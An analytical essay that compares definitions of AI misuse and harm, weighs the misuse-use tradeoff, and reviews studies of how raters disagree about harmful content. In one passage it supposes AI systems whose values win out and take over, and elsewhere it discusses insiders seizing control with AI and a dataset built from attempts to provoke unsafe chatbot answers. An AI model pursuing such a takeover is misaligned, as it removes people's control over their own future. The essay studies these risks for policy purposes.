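Several later definitions derive from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which defines malicious use "loosely" as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Its examples include criminals who train machines to hack, armed groups that put weapons on consumer drones, and governments that use AI for surveillance and repression. It leaves out indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when competing groups with no malicious aims cut corners on safety. The paper uses "misuse" more broadly than "malicious use", since it calls algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse.

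Elsewhere they describe their subject as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, adding in brackets "from the victim's point of view". Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, adopt this wording as their definition of "misuse" but drop the bracketed words. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) does the same in its definition of malicious use. Anderljung and Hazell also exclude accidents and incompetent use, so software that is unintentionally biased no longer counts as misuse.

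The missing words matter because they determine whose judgment of harm counts. Suppose a secret police force uses face recognition to find dissidents and sincerely believes that it is protecting the public. The dissidents see this as harm, which is enough to meet Brundage and colleagues' test. Taken literally, though, that test covers far too much. Ordinary police who use the same software to catch a burglar also intend an outcome that is worse for him from his own point of view. Removing the victim's point of view from the definition avoids this problem but leaves unclear whose view an evaluator should use instead.

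In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued for comment a second public draft of its voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The glossary defines misuse risk as the risk that an AI model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm". This is close to circular, but NIST also asks developers to write more specific "threat profiles" that state the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model for it and how harm would follow. The guidelines concern harms to public safety and national security, ranging from biological weapons to intimate images of real people made without their consent.

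NIST's guidelines apply to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of how worried to be about a model, since a criminal may already have better tools, but it doesn't determine whether a particular use is misuse. If a fraudster uses a model to write messages he could have written by hand in a week, the model has added only speed, and the messages are just as fraudulent as if he had written them himself.

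*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". That last condition comes from the purpose sense of misuse. The paper's other categories are misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend), mistakes (it does so unknowingly) and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many parties and which no single party could have prevented by behaving differently. The paper groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. With misuse the user is an adversary, so the remedy is to keep that user away from dangerous capabilities.

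Requiring misuse to go against the developer's intent works for a company deciding whom to keep from using its AI. As a definition, it is odd because harm that the developer intends is not misuse, misalignment or a mistake, and it need not be structural either. Shah and colleagues do say that their four areas are not exhaustive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists scams, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes this category as the intentional use of AI to cause harm. The summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds "or for criminal purposes", which extends the category to breaking a rule. Under that wording, anyone who drafts a leaflet criticising the president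 with a chatbot would be misusing AI in a country where such criticism is a crime.

| Source | Who acts | What they intend | Which harms | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A person or organisation | To undermine somebody else's security | Digital, physical and political, as the victim sees them | No baseline in the definition |
| Anderljung and Hazell | Anyone using AI | A harmful outcome | Reasonably clear cases | No baseline in the definition |
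| NIST | Anyone misusing a model | To cause harm | Harm to public safety or national security | What people could do without the model |
| Shah and colleagues | A user whom the developer opposes | To cause harm | Harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly | No baseline in the definition |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Inside Privacy summarises it | Anyone using AI | To cause harm | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons | No baseline in the summary |

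### Keeping to clear cases

Anderljung and Hazell write that what counts as harmful is value-laden, and conclude that misuse is "an undeniably contentious and political concept". They therefore keep to reasonably clear cases, which are "likely to be seen as harmful to large swathes of society".

This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to work out when society should restrict what AI systems can do, given that restrictions also hinder good uses. Nobody needs a theory of harm to see that automated fraud is worth preventing.

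They may not always keep to clear cases. Their list of potential misuses includes automated fraud, but also images that depict nudity, hate or violence, which would include many paintings and war films. It also includes autonomous weapons, which they say various armed forces have been adopting. They write that American export controls on AI chips are aimed at what the US government *considers* Chinese misuses, which leaves the reader to decide whether the government is right.

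The phrase about large swathes of society is also ambiguous. It more likely means that many people would judge the use harmful than that the harm falls on many people, since Anderljung and Hazell plainly count a fake nude of one person as misuse. But if misuse were defined by what many people judge harmful, they would be committed to something like the disfavour view, and a government that used AI, with broad public support, to persecute a small minority would not be misusing it.

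They don't seem to believe this. One of their main examples is the Chinese government's use of AI in persecuting the Uyghurs, and they support it with a UN report on possible crimes against humanity, not with a survey of Chinese opinion. So they probably treat wide agreement as evidence that a use is harmful, which a defender of the normative view can accept.

Even so, choosing clear cases as examples doesn't explain what makes them clear. Agreeing that phishing is misuse doesn't settle whether the campaign advert with invented scenes is misuse too. To decide that, an evaluator has to say what the advert does or doesn't have in common with phishing.

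### Trying to save time or make money

The requirement of intent excludes a lot of what people ordinarily call misuse. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separated malicious use, which aims to harm the recipient, from "non-malicious misuse", where someone is "just trying to save time or make a buck". They gave several examples:

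- students who cheat on their homework
- people who swamped a science-fiction magazine with machine-written submissions
- the news site CNET, which published investment advice full of errors
- a university that sent out a condolence message written by a bot after a shooting
- spam that people write to catch search engines.

On Anderljung and Hazell's definition, "non-malicious misuse" is very nearly a contradiction in terms.

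Narayanan and Kapoor had a practical reason for the distinction. A provider can try to train a chatbot to refuse to write disinformation, but it can't stop students from having it write essays, because their requests look like any other request for an essay. They also said they knew of no documented malicious use of language models outside research. That is no longer true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and attackers associated with states now actively use general-purpose AI in their operations.

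"Trying to make a buck" also describes the fraudster. He probably has nothing against the people he writes to and would happily take the money from somebody else. But he gets nothing unless his victims lose their passwords or savings. The people who flooded the magazine with stories didn't need the editors to be overwhelmed, and would have been glad if there had been enough editors to read everything. So a workable intention condition has to include harm used as a means, as well as harm wanted for its own sake.

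This repair settles the fraudster's case but not the student's. The student's plan works only if the teacher believes something false. If deceiving a teacher is itself a harm, the student intends harm, though Narayanan and Kapoor find it obvious that homework cheating is not malicious.

The campaign adverts raise the same problem. Shah and colleagues report that most publicly known misuse involves manipulating information, and one of their examples is deepfakes that bolster a candidate's image. A campaign that makes such videos wants votes and may not want to hurt anyone. It intends harm only if misleading voters harms them, and evidence about the campaign's motives can't settle whether it does.

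People also sometimes do things that look like misuse for harmless reasons. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Harvard student who in 2019 used a language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them what had happened. In another of their cases, two researchers made a drug-discovery system favour toxicity instead of penalising it, to find out what would happen, and within hours had a list of over 40,000 toxic molecules. Neither the student nor the researchers seem to have wanted to hurt anyone, so by the definition neither case is misuse, although the list would have been just as dangerous if someone malicious had obtained it.

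Someone can also intend harm and fail to cause any. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an incompetent assassin can be charged with attempted murder. If misuse works the same way, a fraudster whose messages all end up in spam folders has still misused AI, although a count of harms would not include his case.

Providers also can't see users' intentions. Someone who asks a chatbot how best to break into a particular network may be a criminal or a security consultant hired by the network's owner. A phishing message can read much like a marketing email. There is still a fact about what the person intended, but a filter that is said to detect misuse in this sense only produces a guess about that intention, based on the text and perhaps on the user's other requests.

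### The dispute over accident and misuse

People who worry about AI causing human extinction have often divided the risk into accidents and misuse. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that neither word fits the most likely route to disaster, in which companies deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it and others bear much of the risk. He compared this to climate change. He argued that calling the result an accident would make it sound unpredictable and excuse people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that someone set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, he wrote, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

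Many of the replies defended the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. By contrast, he said, "structural" risk sounds to him as if nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful.

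Steven Byrnes defended the underlying distinction. He said newcomers tend to assume that anyone who talks about AI killing everybody means that some person will order it to, so there has to be a way to say that the people who switched the system on didn't want this. Another commenter, zeshen, thought the categories were useful for choosing remedies. In zeshen's examples, the remedy is better safety procedures when an actor fires a real gun thinking it's a prop, and better laws and security when there is a school shooting. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

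Byrnes nevertheless came to agree that accident and misuse don't cover every case. His example was a war in which both countries use very powerful AI to win and the fighting wipes out humanity. The systems do what their generals want, so this is not an accident in his sense, but he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Krueger said that his main objection was to using the two words as a dichotomy, not to the words themselves.

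Rob Bensinger proposed the simpler test of whether the developers intended the bad result. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the result or merely that it was a known or predictable outcome of what they did. For defining misuse, this question is the most important part of their exchange.

### Harm that people accept

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) starts from the usual definition, on which misuse means that the people involved wanted the bad outcome. She then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system to plan his business strategy. His business will thrive with the system and struggle without it. He suspects that if everyone uses such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. Eventually the systems put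 all the resources in the universe into keeping a host of 21st-century businesses flourishing, which makes the future worthless.

Grace thinks this sounds like misuse, because people like Bob chose it knowingly. It is also misalignment, because the AI systems' values win out. For the legislators or the system's makers, letting Bob decide may have been an accident. In her view, the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the systems' values, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

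Bob doesn't intend the harm even as a means. His business would do just as well if the AI systems never took over, and he would presumably prefer that they didn't. If misuse requires intended harm, Bob isn't misusing AI, and neither is anyone else who contributes to the takeover, which might be the worst outcome in history.

One response is to count foreseen harm as well as intended harm, but on its own this is much too broad. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write better adverts can foresee that the bakery across the road will lose customers, and nobody calls that misuse. Criminal law handles similar cases through recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. That would separate Bob from the bakery, but it requires judging which risks are justified, so the definition would no longer rest only on facts about what people had in mind.

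It is also harder to say who the misuser is, because Bob's purchase makes almost no difference by itself. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones makes a related point about scientists in *When Intent Isn't Enough*. He argues that asking what researchers intended captures only a small part of where responsibility lies, because data and tools move between settings that no single person oversees. Health data, for example, can end up stigmatising the group it came from. In such cases it may be more useful to ask who could have noticed the risk and acted on it than to look for a misuser.

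One could instead keep the narrow definition and accept that misuse is only one kind of wrongful use. But "there was no misuse" would then be very weak reassurance, because it would be true of Bob and of every company that believes its system is dangerous but deploys it because a competitor is about to deploy one.

### Misuse by people who have permission

Some AI safety researchers argue that "misuse" conflates two threats with different remedies. In one, people who are currently weak gain the ability to do enormous damage. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to help design a biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious attempt to develop such weapons without AI and failed. This threat is severe mainly where AI helps attackers more than defenders. Developers can respond by training models to refuse such requests or by leaving dangerous knowledge out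 of the training data.

In the other, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to seize permanent control and then watch the population more closely than any past regime could. The chief executive of an AI company might use its most advanced system to do something similar. Training the public version of a model to refuse does little to stop someone who can order a version that doesn't. Good computer security doesn't help much either, because it protects against theft and these people don't need to steal anything.

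Terrorists who use AI are misusing it in every sense, because they mean to do harm, break the provider's usage policy and probably the law, and act against the developer's wishes. A company that blocks unauthorised use therefore also prevents misuse by terrorists, but it may not stop powerful insiders. A chief executive may decide what the company intends and what its policy permits, and a government can change the law, so either could deliberately do very great harm without exceeding their authority.

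Shah and colleagues' added condition that misuse must go against the developer's intent therefore excludes some of the worst cases. How many it excludes depends on who counts as "the developer". One could say that a company didn't intend something its chief executive did without the knowledge of the board and staff, but not something the board approved.

NIST handles this better, because its glossary defines unauthorised access separately from misuse risk. Its draft also suggests protections against a developer's own employees, such as logging what they do with a model and requiring several people to be present when anyone uses it. These measures can also slow down an executive if the only version of the model that will assist with harm is one that others have to unlock. They do little to stop a government that uses its own copy of a model for routine surveillance of dissidents.

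The researchers who draw this distinction also warn that using one word for both can mislead. A company that says it is working on misuse may mean only that it is making its chatbot refuse to help terrorists, while listeners assume the work also covers what the company or its government might do.

When a state agency uses AI to search its citizens' data, lawfully and for its own purposes, whether it is misusing the system in the harm sense depends on why it wants the names. If it is looking for critics of the government to arrest, it intends to harm them, and the search is misuse even though it is permitted. If it is looking for people who have never claimed a pension they are owed, an almost identical search is meant to help them.

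## What counts as harm, and how far the answer depends on values

Suppose the state agency searches its citizens' data for people who have underpaid their taxes. Its staff want those people to receive bills and fines, which will leave them poorer. Whether the staff intend harm depends on what counts as harm, so the harm sense of misuse can be no more objective than the concept of harm. In studying harm, some philosophers ask when an event makes a person's life go worse, while others, thinking about criminal law, ask which effects on other people entitle the state to step in.

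### Worse off than otherwise

The dominant definitions of harm compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. A fraudster's message harms his victim, for example, because she would still have her savings if it had never arrived. Applying this account seems to require only a prediction, with no moral judgment.

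Judging harm by a prediction of what would otherwise have happened causes trouble, however. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, imagine the Joker spraying tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't done that, he would have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. Batman ends up better off than he would have been, so the account implies that the Joker didn't harm him, which is absurd. It also implies that a fraudster who takes £500 from a pensioner with a chatbot's help doesn't harm her, if he would have phoned her and taken £5,000 had the chatbot refused.

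The account's main rival defines harming someone as causing them to be in a bad state. It has counterexamples too. Being dead is arguably not bad in itself, so one version implies that painless killing is harmless. Johansson and Risberg conclude that to harm someone is simply to affect their well-being adversely. This definition fits the cases, but they don't analyse "adversely affect". The philosopher Ben Bradley was more pessimistic and concluded that the concept of harm should be abandoned, or "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

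According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh raises a newer objection. He argues that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the act nor true that he would not. The pensioner might have kept her £500 or lost it to the next caller. If there is no fact about what would have happened, it doesn't follow from the counterfactual account that the fraudster harmed her. Norcross holds that no act really harms anyone, because claims about harm are true only relative to a context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.

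Formal definitions of harm still require someone to choose a comparison. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) takes as inputs a score for each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a default score. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) tests it on a robbery in which Alice takes some money from Bob and Eve gives him the same amount, so he ends up with as much as he started with. *Counterfactual harm* treats not robbing Bob as the default action and measures the harm as the sum Alice took. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the answer depends on what someone decides Bob could properly expect. If the default is what he ends up with, Alice did no harm. If the default is what he would have had with Eve's gift and no robbery, the harm is again the full sum.

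### Better off in what respect

The counterfactual account also leaves open what it means to be well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say certain things, such as relationships and accomplishment, are good for people in themselves.

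The choice hardly matters for the fraud victim, because losing her savings will distress her, frustrate her plans and probably deprive her of something on the list. It matters when the victim never finds out. According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, classical utilitarians don't think that an unfulfilled desire harms someone who will never know about it, while preference utilitarians such as R. M. Hare do. But if every desire counts, a religious person who wants other people to change what they do in private is harmed whenever they carry on. An evaluator who wants to ignore that desire needs a reason beyond the facts about what the religious person wants.

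Defenders of the counterfactual account often present its neutrality between theories of well-being as a strength. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, calls that neutrality "illusory". *Harm as negative prudential value*, however, offers a definition that doesn't presuppose any substantive theory of well-being. Even if that succeeds, an evaluator who applies it to someone who never finds out what happened must still decide whether the event was bad for that person.

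### Wrongful setbacks to interests

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg sought a definition of harm to fit John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, explains and defends Feinberg's solution. People have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health or property. Harming someone can mean setting back one of their interests or treating them unjustly. Feinberg counts as harm only what does both, a *wrongful* setback to interests. If a sneeze knocks over a very frail man, it sets back his interests, but the person who sneezed hasn't wronged him. Feinberg also notes that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but only people can invade an interest in the way the law requires.

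This explains why the bakery with the better adverts doesn't harm the one across the road, though its owners foresee taking customers away. It also gives a plausible answer about the tax agency, whose staff intend no harm if the taxes are fair.

But the account needs a theory of which setbacks are wrongs. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib takes up Joseph Raz's view that harm is "a normative concept acquiring its specific meaning from the moral theory" around it. He shows that the word rules out very little. A government can argue that it has a duty to provide certain conditions, that people have an interest in them, and that failing to provide them would therefore harm people. This form of argument can support compulsory seat belts, but also an inquisition, if heresy leads to eternal damnation. To reject the inquisition, one has to reject the theory behind it.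 Tahzib suggests mostly dropping the word "harm" and arguing directly about theories of morality and justice.

Cohen accepts that nobody can define harm without relying on values, but he doesn't think this makes the idea useless. Some cases are clear, and people can reason by analogy from those to the contested ones. If Joe kills Nancy, that looks like a harm that justifies interfering with him, until it turns out that she was trying to kill him. This approach is sensible, and evaluators can apply it by asking whether the campaign's invented scenes wrong voters in the way that a phishing message wrongs its recipients.

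### Three hard cases

Police with a warrant might use a language model to read a suspect's private messages. If the messages help to convict him, he is worse off than if nobody had read them, so on the counterfactual account the search harmed him, even if he is guilty. But if officers would otherwise have read all the messages by hand, using the model did him no harm on that account. If he is innocent and never learns of the search, whether it harmed him depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say it did not, while a desire theorist would say it did if he wanted his messages to stay private.

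Feinberg's account handles the guilty suspect better, because a justified search doesn't wrong him. But a warrant shows that a search is legal, not that it is justified. A judge may sign a warrant under an unjust law to read a dissident's messages, and an evaluator needs a view about justice to see what is wrong with that. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has the same gap. It lists freedom from "undue surveillance" and respect for "legitimate authority" among the values a model should weigh, in no particular order, so whoever applies the list has to decide which surveillance is undue and which authority is legitimate.

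The theories diverge even more over a sexual image that only its maker sees. Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague without her consent. He shows it to nobody, deletes it, and she never finds out. He has no wish to hurt her, so whether this is misuse in the harm sense depends on whether making the picture is itself a harm. A hedonist using the counterfactual account has to say it is not, because the picture makes no difference to her experiences. A desire theorist will probably say it is, since the colleague would very likely want him not to make it.

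On Feinberg's account, he harmed her only if he wronged her. Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that he did. Benn observes that the usual objections to deepfake pornography are about its effects on viewers, on other victims or on women as a group, so they don't explain the complaint of the person in the picture. Privacy doesn't explain it either if he started from a public photograph, because the result reveals nothing about her actual private life. Benn argues that making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent. The image can be "of" her because people could recognise her in it, or because he made it from a photograph of her.

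Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, replies that missing consent can't fully explain what is wrong with deepfake porn. A fake video of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, eating an apple would also be made without her consent, but few people would think it nearly as bad as a sexual one. Räsänen concludes that there must be something special about sex, and thinks that people who accept online sex work will struggle to say what it is. He also notes that the philosophers Story and Jenkins doubt that making sexual deepfakes for private use is inherently wrong. So an evaluator needs a view about sex to decide what is wrong in these cases.

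Even if Benn is right that the man wronged his colleague, he harmed her in Feinberg's sense only if he also set back one of her interests. Räsänen thinks a person can be wronged without being harmed, and gives the example of a rape whose unconscious victim never learns of it. One could reply that people have an interest in controlling what others do with their bodies and likenesses, whether or not they find out. That is a plausible claim about what is good for people, but a hedonist will reject it.

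McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, make a case for criminalising creation that depends less on these disputes. Creating a deepfake produces a file that its maker may later share, or that may leak by accident or through hacking. Evidence about how often files are shared or leak bears on this argument, which is weaker when the maker deletes the file at once. They also argue that creating such images chills women's speech, which can be true of a widespread practice but hardly of a single image kept secret.

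Other harms also result only from the combined acts of many people. Suppose the editors of the science-fiction magazine can read 500 stories a month. One month, 600 people each send a story that a chatbot wrote, and the magazine has to stop taking submissions. If any one of them had held back, the other 599 stories would still have been too many, so on the counterfactual account no individual sender harmed the magazine.

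Neil Feit has proposed that acts can do harm as a group even if none does so alone. Roughly, the group responsible is the smallest one without which the victim would have been better off. *Plural harm: plural problems* and other papers dispute this principle. In the magazine's case, any 100 of the 600 stories would form such a group, so the principle doesn't identify particular culprits. On Feinberg's account, each sender did harm only if he had a duty to hold back. Some moral theories include a duty not to join in a damaging practice, while others judge each act by its own effects.

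### Preventing misuse and allowing use

When no individual is clearly a misuser, evaluators may do better to ask which uses to allow. Restrictions on bad uses also hinder good ones, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They recommend comparing the total harm from the misuses with the total value of the other uses, then asking how much of each a restriction would remove. Crude restrictions can block good uses and miss bad ones. For example, a filter for an image generator might block any request that mentions "breast stroke" but allow one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Good restrictions can benefit nearly everyone. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it.

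In the simplest case, a provider must either answer everyone who makes a certain request or answer nobody. If a share *p* of the people asking will each cause harm *H*, and the rest will each gain a benefit *B*, the average net benefit per person is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Permitting the use is better than forbidding it when this is positive, which means when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Anthropic recommends a similar exercise, in which a model imagines 1,000 people sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find anyway, so the model can give it. But some tasks may be so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one asker in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine to help with even if most askers mean harm. Under the formula, refusing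 at one in a million makes sense only if *H* is at least about a million times *B*. Helping when most askers will do harm makes sense only if *H* is smaller than *B*.

The formula is not neutral between moral theories, because it lets gains to some people make up for harm to others. Someone who thinks no number of small conveniences can justify exposing one person to a grave wrong will reject the calculation.

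### Three evaluators and one tool

A hypothetical AI tool can tell from a photograph where a stranger took it. Most users are curious or planning a holiday, but one in a thousand is trying to find somebody who is hiding from them, so *p* is 0.001.

Asha thinks that helping one of these stalkers is 500 times as bad as helping an ordinary user is good, so her threshold is 1/501, or about 0.002, and she permits the tool. Boris thinks it is 5,000 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, and he forbids it. Per thousand users, both count 999 units of benefit, but Asha counts 500 units of harm and Boris counts 5,000. Carmen thinks that locating a stranger from a photograph is an intrusion even when the user is merely curious. To her, the benefit that Asha and Boris count is a further harm, so she forbids the tool even if *p* is zero.

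A dispute about *p* is factual. Someone with Asha's values who believed three users in a thousand were stalkers would forbid the tool, and good data about its users could show who was right. Parts of *H* are factual too, such as how often the tool finds the stalker's target and whether the stalker would have found her without it.

Asha and Boris may agree on all of this and still disagree about how much a stalker's success matters compared with other people's convenience. More data about users won't remove this disagreement, because it is about weights. But it affects what they would do only when *p* is between 0.0002 and 0.002. Below that range both would permit the tool, and above it both would forbid it. A better-aimed restriction could also lead them to the same decision. Suppose the provider could turn away nine in ten stalkers and only one in a hundred other users. By Boris's count,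 the expected harm per thousand users would fall from 5,000 units to 500, while the benefit would fall only from 999 to about 989, so he could permit the tool as well.

None of this would change Carmen's mind, because she disagrees with the other two about what is good. Her kind of reasoning can lead to the same verdict as weighing harms against benefits. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from pictures of people, as an example of harms that outweigh benefits, and include it among capabilities that "we simply should prefer not to exist". Someone who reasoned like Carmen would reject the app without weighing anything, because she would not count its customers' enjoyment as a benefit. Many people would agree with her about DeepNude but not about photographs.

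Researchers who measure how often evaluators disagree can't tell from the verdicts alone which kind of disagreement they have found. Boris and Carmen both forbid the tool, but their reasons would lead them to opposite verdicts once the filter was in place.

### Uses worth prohibiting that are not misuse

If Boris decides and there is no filter, the provider withdraws the tool from everyone. But 999 in every 1,000 users did not misuse it in the harm sense, since they neither meant nor did any harm. Boris can agree with that, because he objects to making the tool available and needn't accuse any particular user.

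Anthropic's document applies this reasoning to weapons. It says a model should not give real help towards biological or chemical weapons, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high. A genuine researcher who asks is not misusing the model, but the company may still be right to refuse. The document also says a model can decline to give information that is nearly always harmless but occasionally dangerous, while making clear that the user is probably not malicious. Anderljung and Hazell give the similar example of restrictions on many chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons, even though buyers may have innocent uses for them.

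Anyone who gets round a prohibition is misusing the system in the sense of breaking a rule. There may be a good reason to obey the rule, such as that exceptions would make it useless against the few dangerous users. But breaking it is a different fault from trying to hurt someone. If a provider following Boris's rule announced that it had blocked 1,000 attempts at misuse, about one would have come from a stalker.

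Some kinds of help should be allowed even though people can misuse them. A fraudster who has a chatbot correct the spelling in his fake bank messages is misusing it, but it would be foolish to prohibit spelling correction, which adds little to the fraud and helps many other people.

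## How far people, benchmarks and states disagree about harmful use

Asha, Boris and Carmen are invented, so their disagreement shows only how people could disagree about harmful use. Researchers measure actual disagreement by paying people to rate chatbot conversations, images and requests. The raters agree fairly well about plainly harmless and plainly harmful cases, and much less about the cases in between.

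### Experts against the crowd

Safety datasets usually have three to five raters per conversation and treat the outcome as the right answer. To see how much disagreement this hides, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After removing 19 unreliable raters, they had 104 ratings of every conversation, plus a label from in-house safety experts.

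The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the experts being stricter, which isn't surprising, since they also write the guidelines for raters.

In this study, a rater counted as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions. Some were about serious and immediate harm, but others were about whether the chatbot had engaged in a controversial topic or promoted a brand. Someone can object to a chatbot recommending a brand of shoes without thinking it harms anyone.

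### Borderline requests and images

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for requests that people disagree about. They had a language model write 62,612 requests at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150, mostly from the middle levels. One hundred American raters scored every selected request from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). The scores varied most from the middle of the range upwards. One divisive request asked what the academic literature records about objects that people use to harm themselves, which a nurse or somebody in danger might ask.

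The content of a request mattered far more than who rated it. Features such as crime or harm to children explained 27% of the variation in scores, while the raters' backgrounds and attitudes explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis also allowed for combinations of traits. Raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

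Individuals still seem to apply fairly stable standards of their own. Given 100 of a person's scores, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other scores with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. Some of that improvement may only reflect how people use the scale. For example, someone who scores every request ten points higher than others do is easier to predict from their own scores, even if they agree with everyone else about which requests are worse.

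People also disagree about images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. But the researchers favoured images that had already divided trained raters, so this figure is weak evidence of how much people agree about ordinary images.

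The differences between groups were real but small. A woman was more likely than a man to give an image the higher harm score, with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure was 0.57. When raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image, the figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Part of the difference between groups therefore seems to come from how an image affects the raters themselves.

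All of these raters judged words or pictures rather than uses. They couldn't see who was asking or why, so two people with identical values might score the self-harm question differently because only one imagines the nurse. Asha and Boris would call that a dispute about *p*, the share of users who will do harm. The raters would also miss some uses. If the state agency asked a chatbot to sort a table of citizens by age and address, the request would look like office work.

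### Where people converge

*PluriHarms* raters scored direct dangers, such as crime, self-harm and harm to children, higher than psychological and social harms. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, annotators agreed strongly on what was safe and what was harmful, but much less on a middle category, "sensitive". This was partly because the researchers also applied the "sensitive" label when no label had a majority.

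*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports on 225 prompts that several people labelled. When annotators disagreed, they typically differed by one step on the scale and still agreed on whether the prompt was safe or harmful.

There is less evidence about whole countries. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans about how AI systems should moderate content. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support. People backed goals such as fairness more cautiously, particularly in Germany. But people who favour "safety" can still disagree about whether a given picture is unsafe.

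*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses harms specific to each country. It uses AI judges to score the answers and checks those judges against human experts in seven countries, including South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Because there was only one annotator per country, the check can't show how much people within a country disagree.

AI judges can also make agreement look greater than it is. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models and a group of people rated how harmful various stereotypes were, and the models agreed with one another more than the people did. If a benchmark uses only language models as judges, a near-unanimous verdict may reflect the models' similarity more than any human consensus.

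### Mistakes, unclear rules and values

Not all disagreement is about values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements in two existing datasets into three kinds:

- Some are plain errors, as when an annotator who should be judging the chatbot's answer judges the user's question instead.
- Some come from unclear policy. A chatbot may decline to give an answer but explain how to search for it, and the instructions don't say whether that is safe.
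- Some reflect different values, for instance about whether factual answers on sexual behaviour are acceptable.

An experiment in *BabelSafe* (2026) gives an idea of how much people would still disagree if values played no part. Ten annotators judged each item only on whether it broke a written safety rule they were shown. For chatbot answers that the researchers intended to be borderline, 72.6% of individual judgments matched the dataset's label. The figure ranged only from 69.5% to 75% across 13 language settings.

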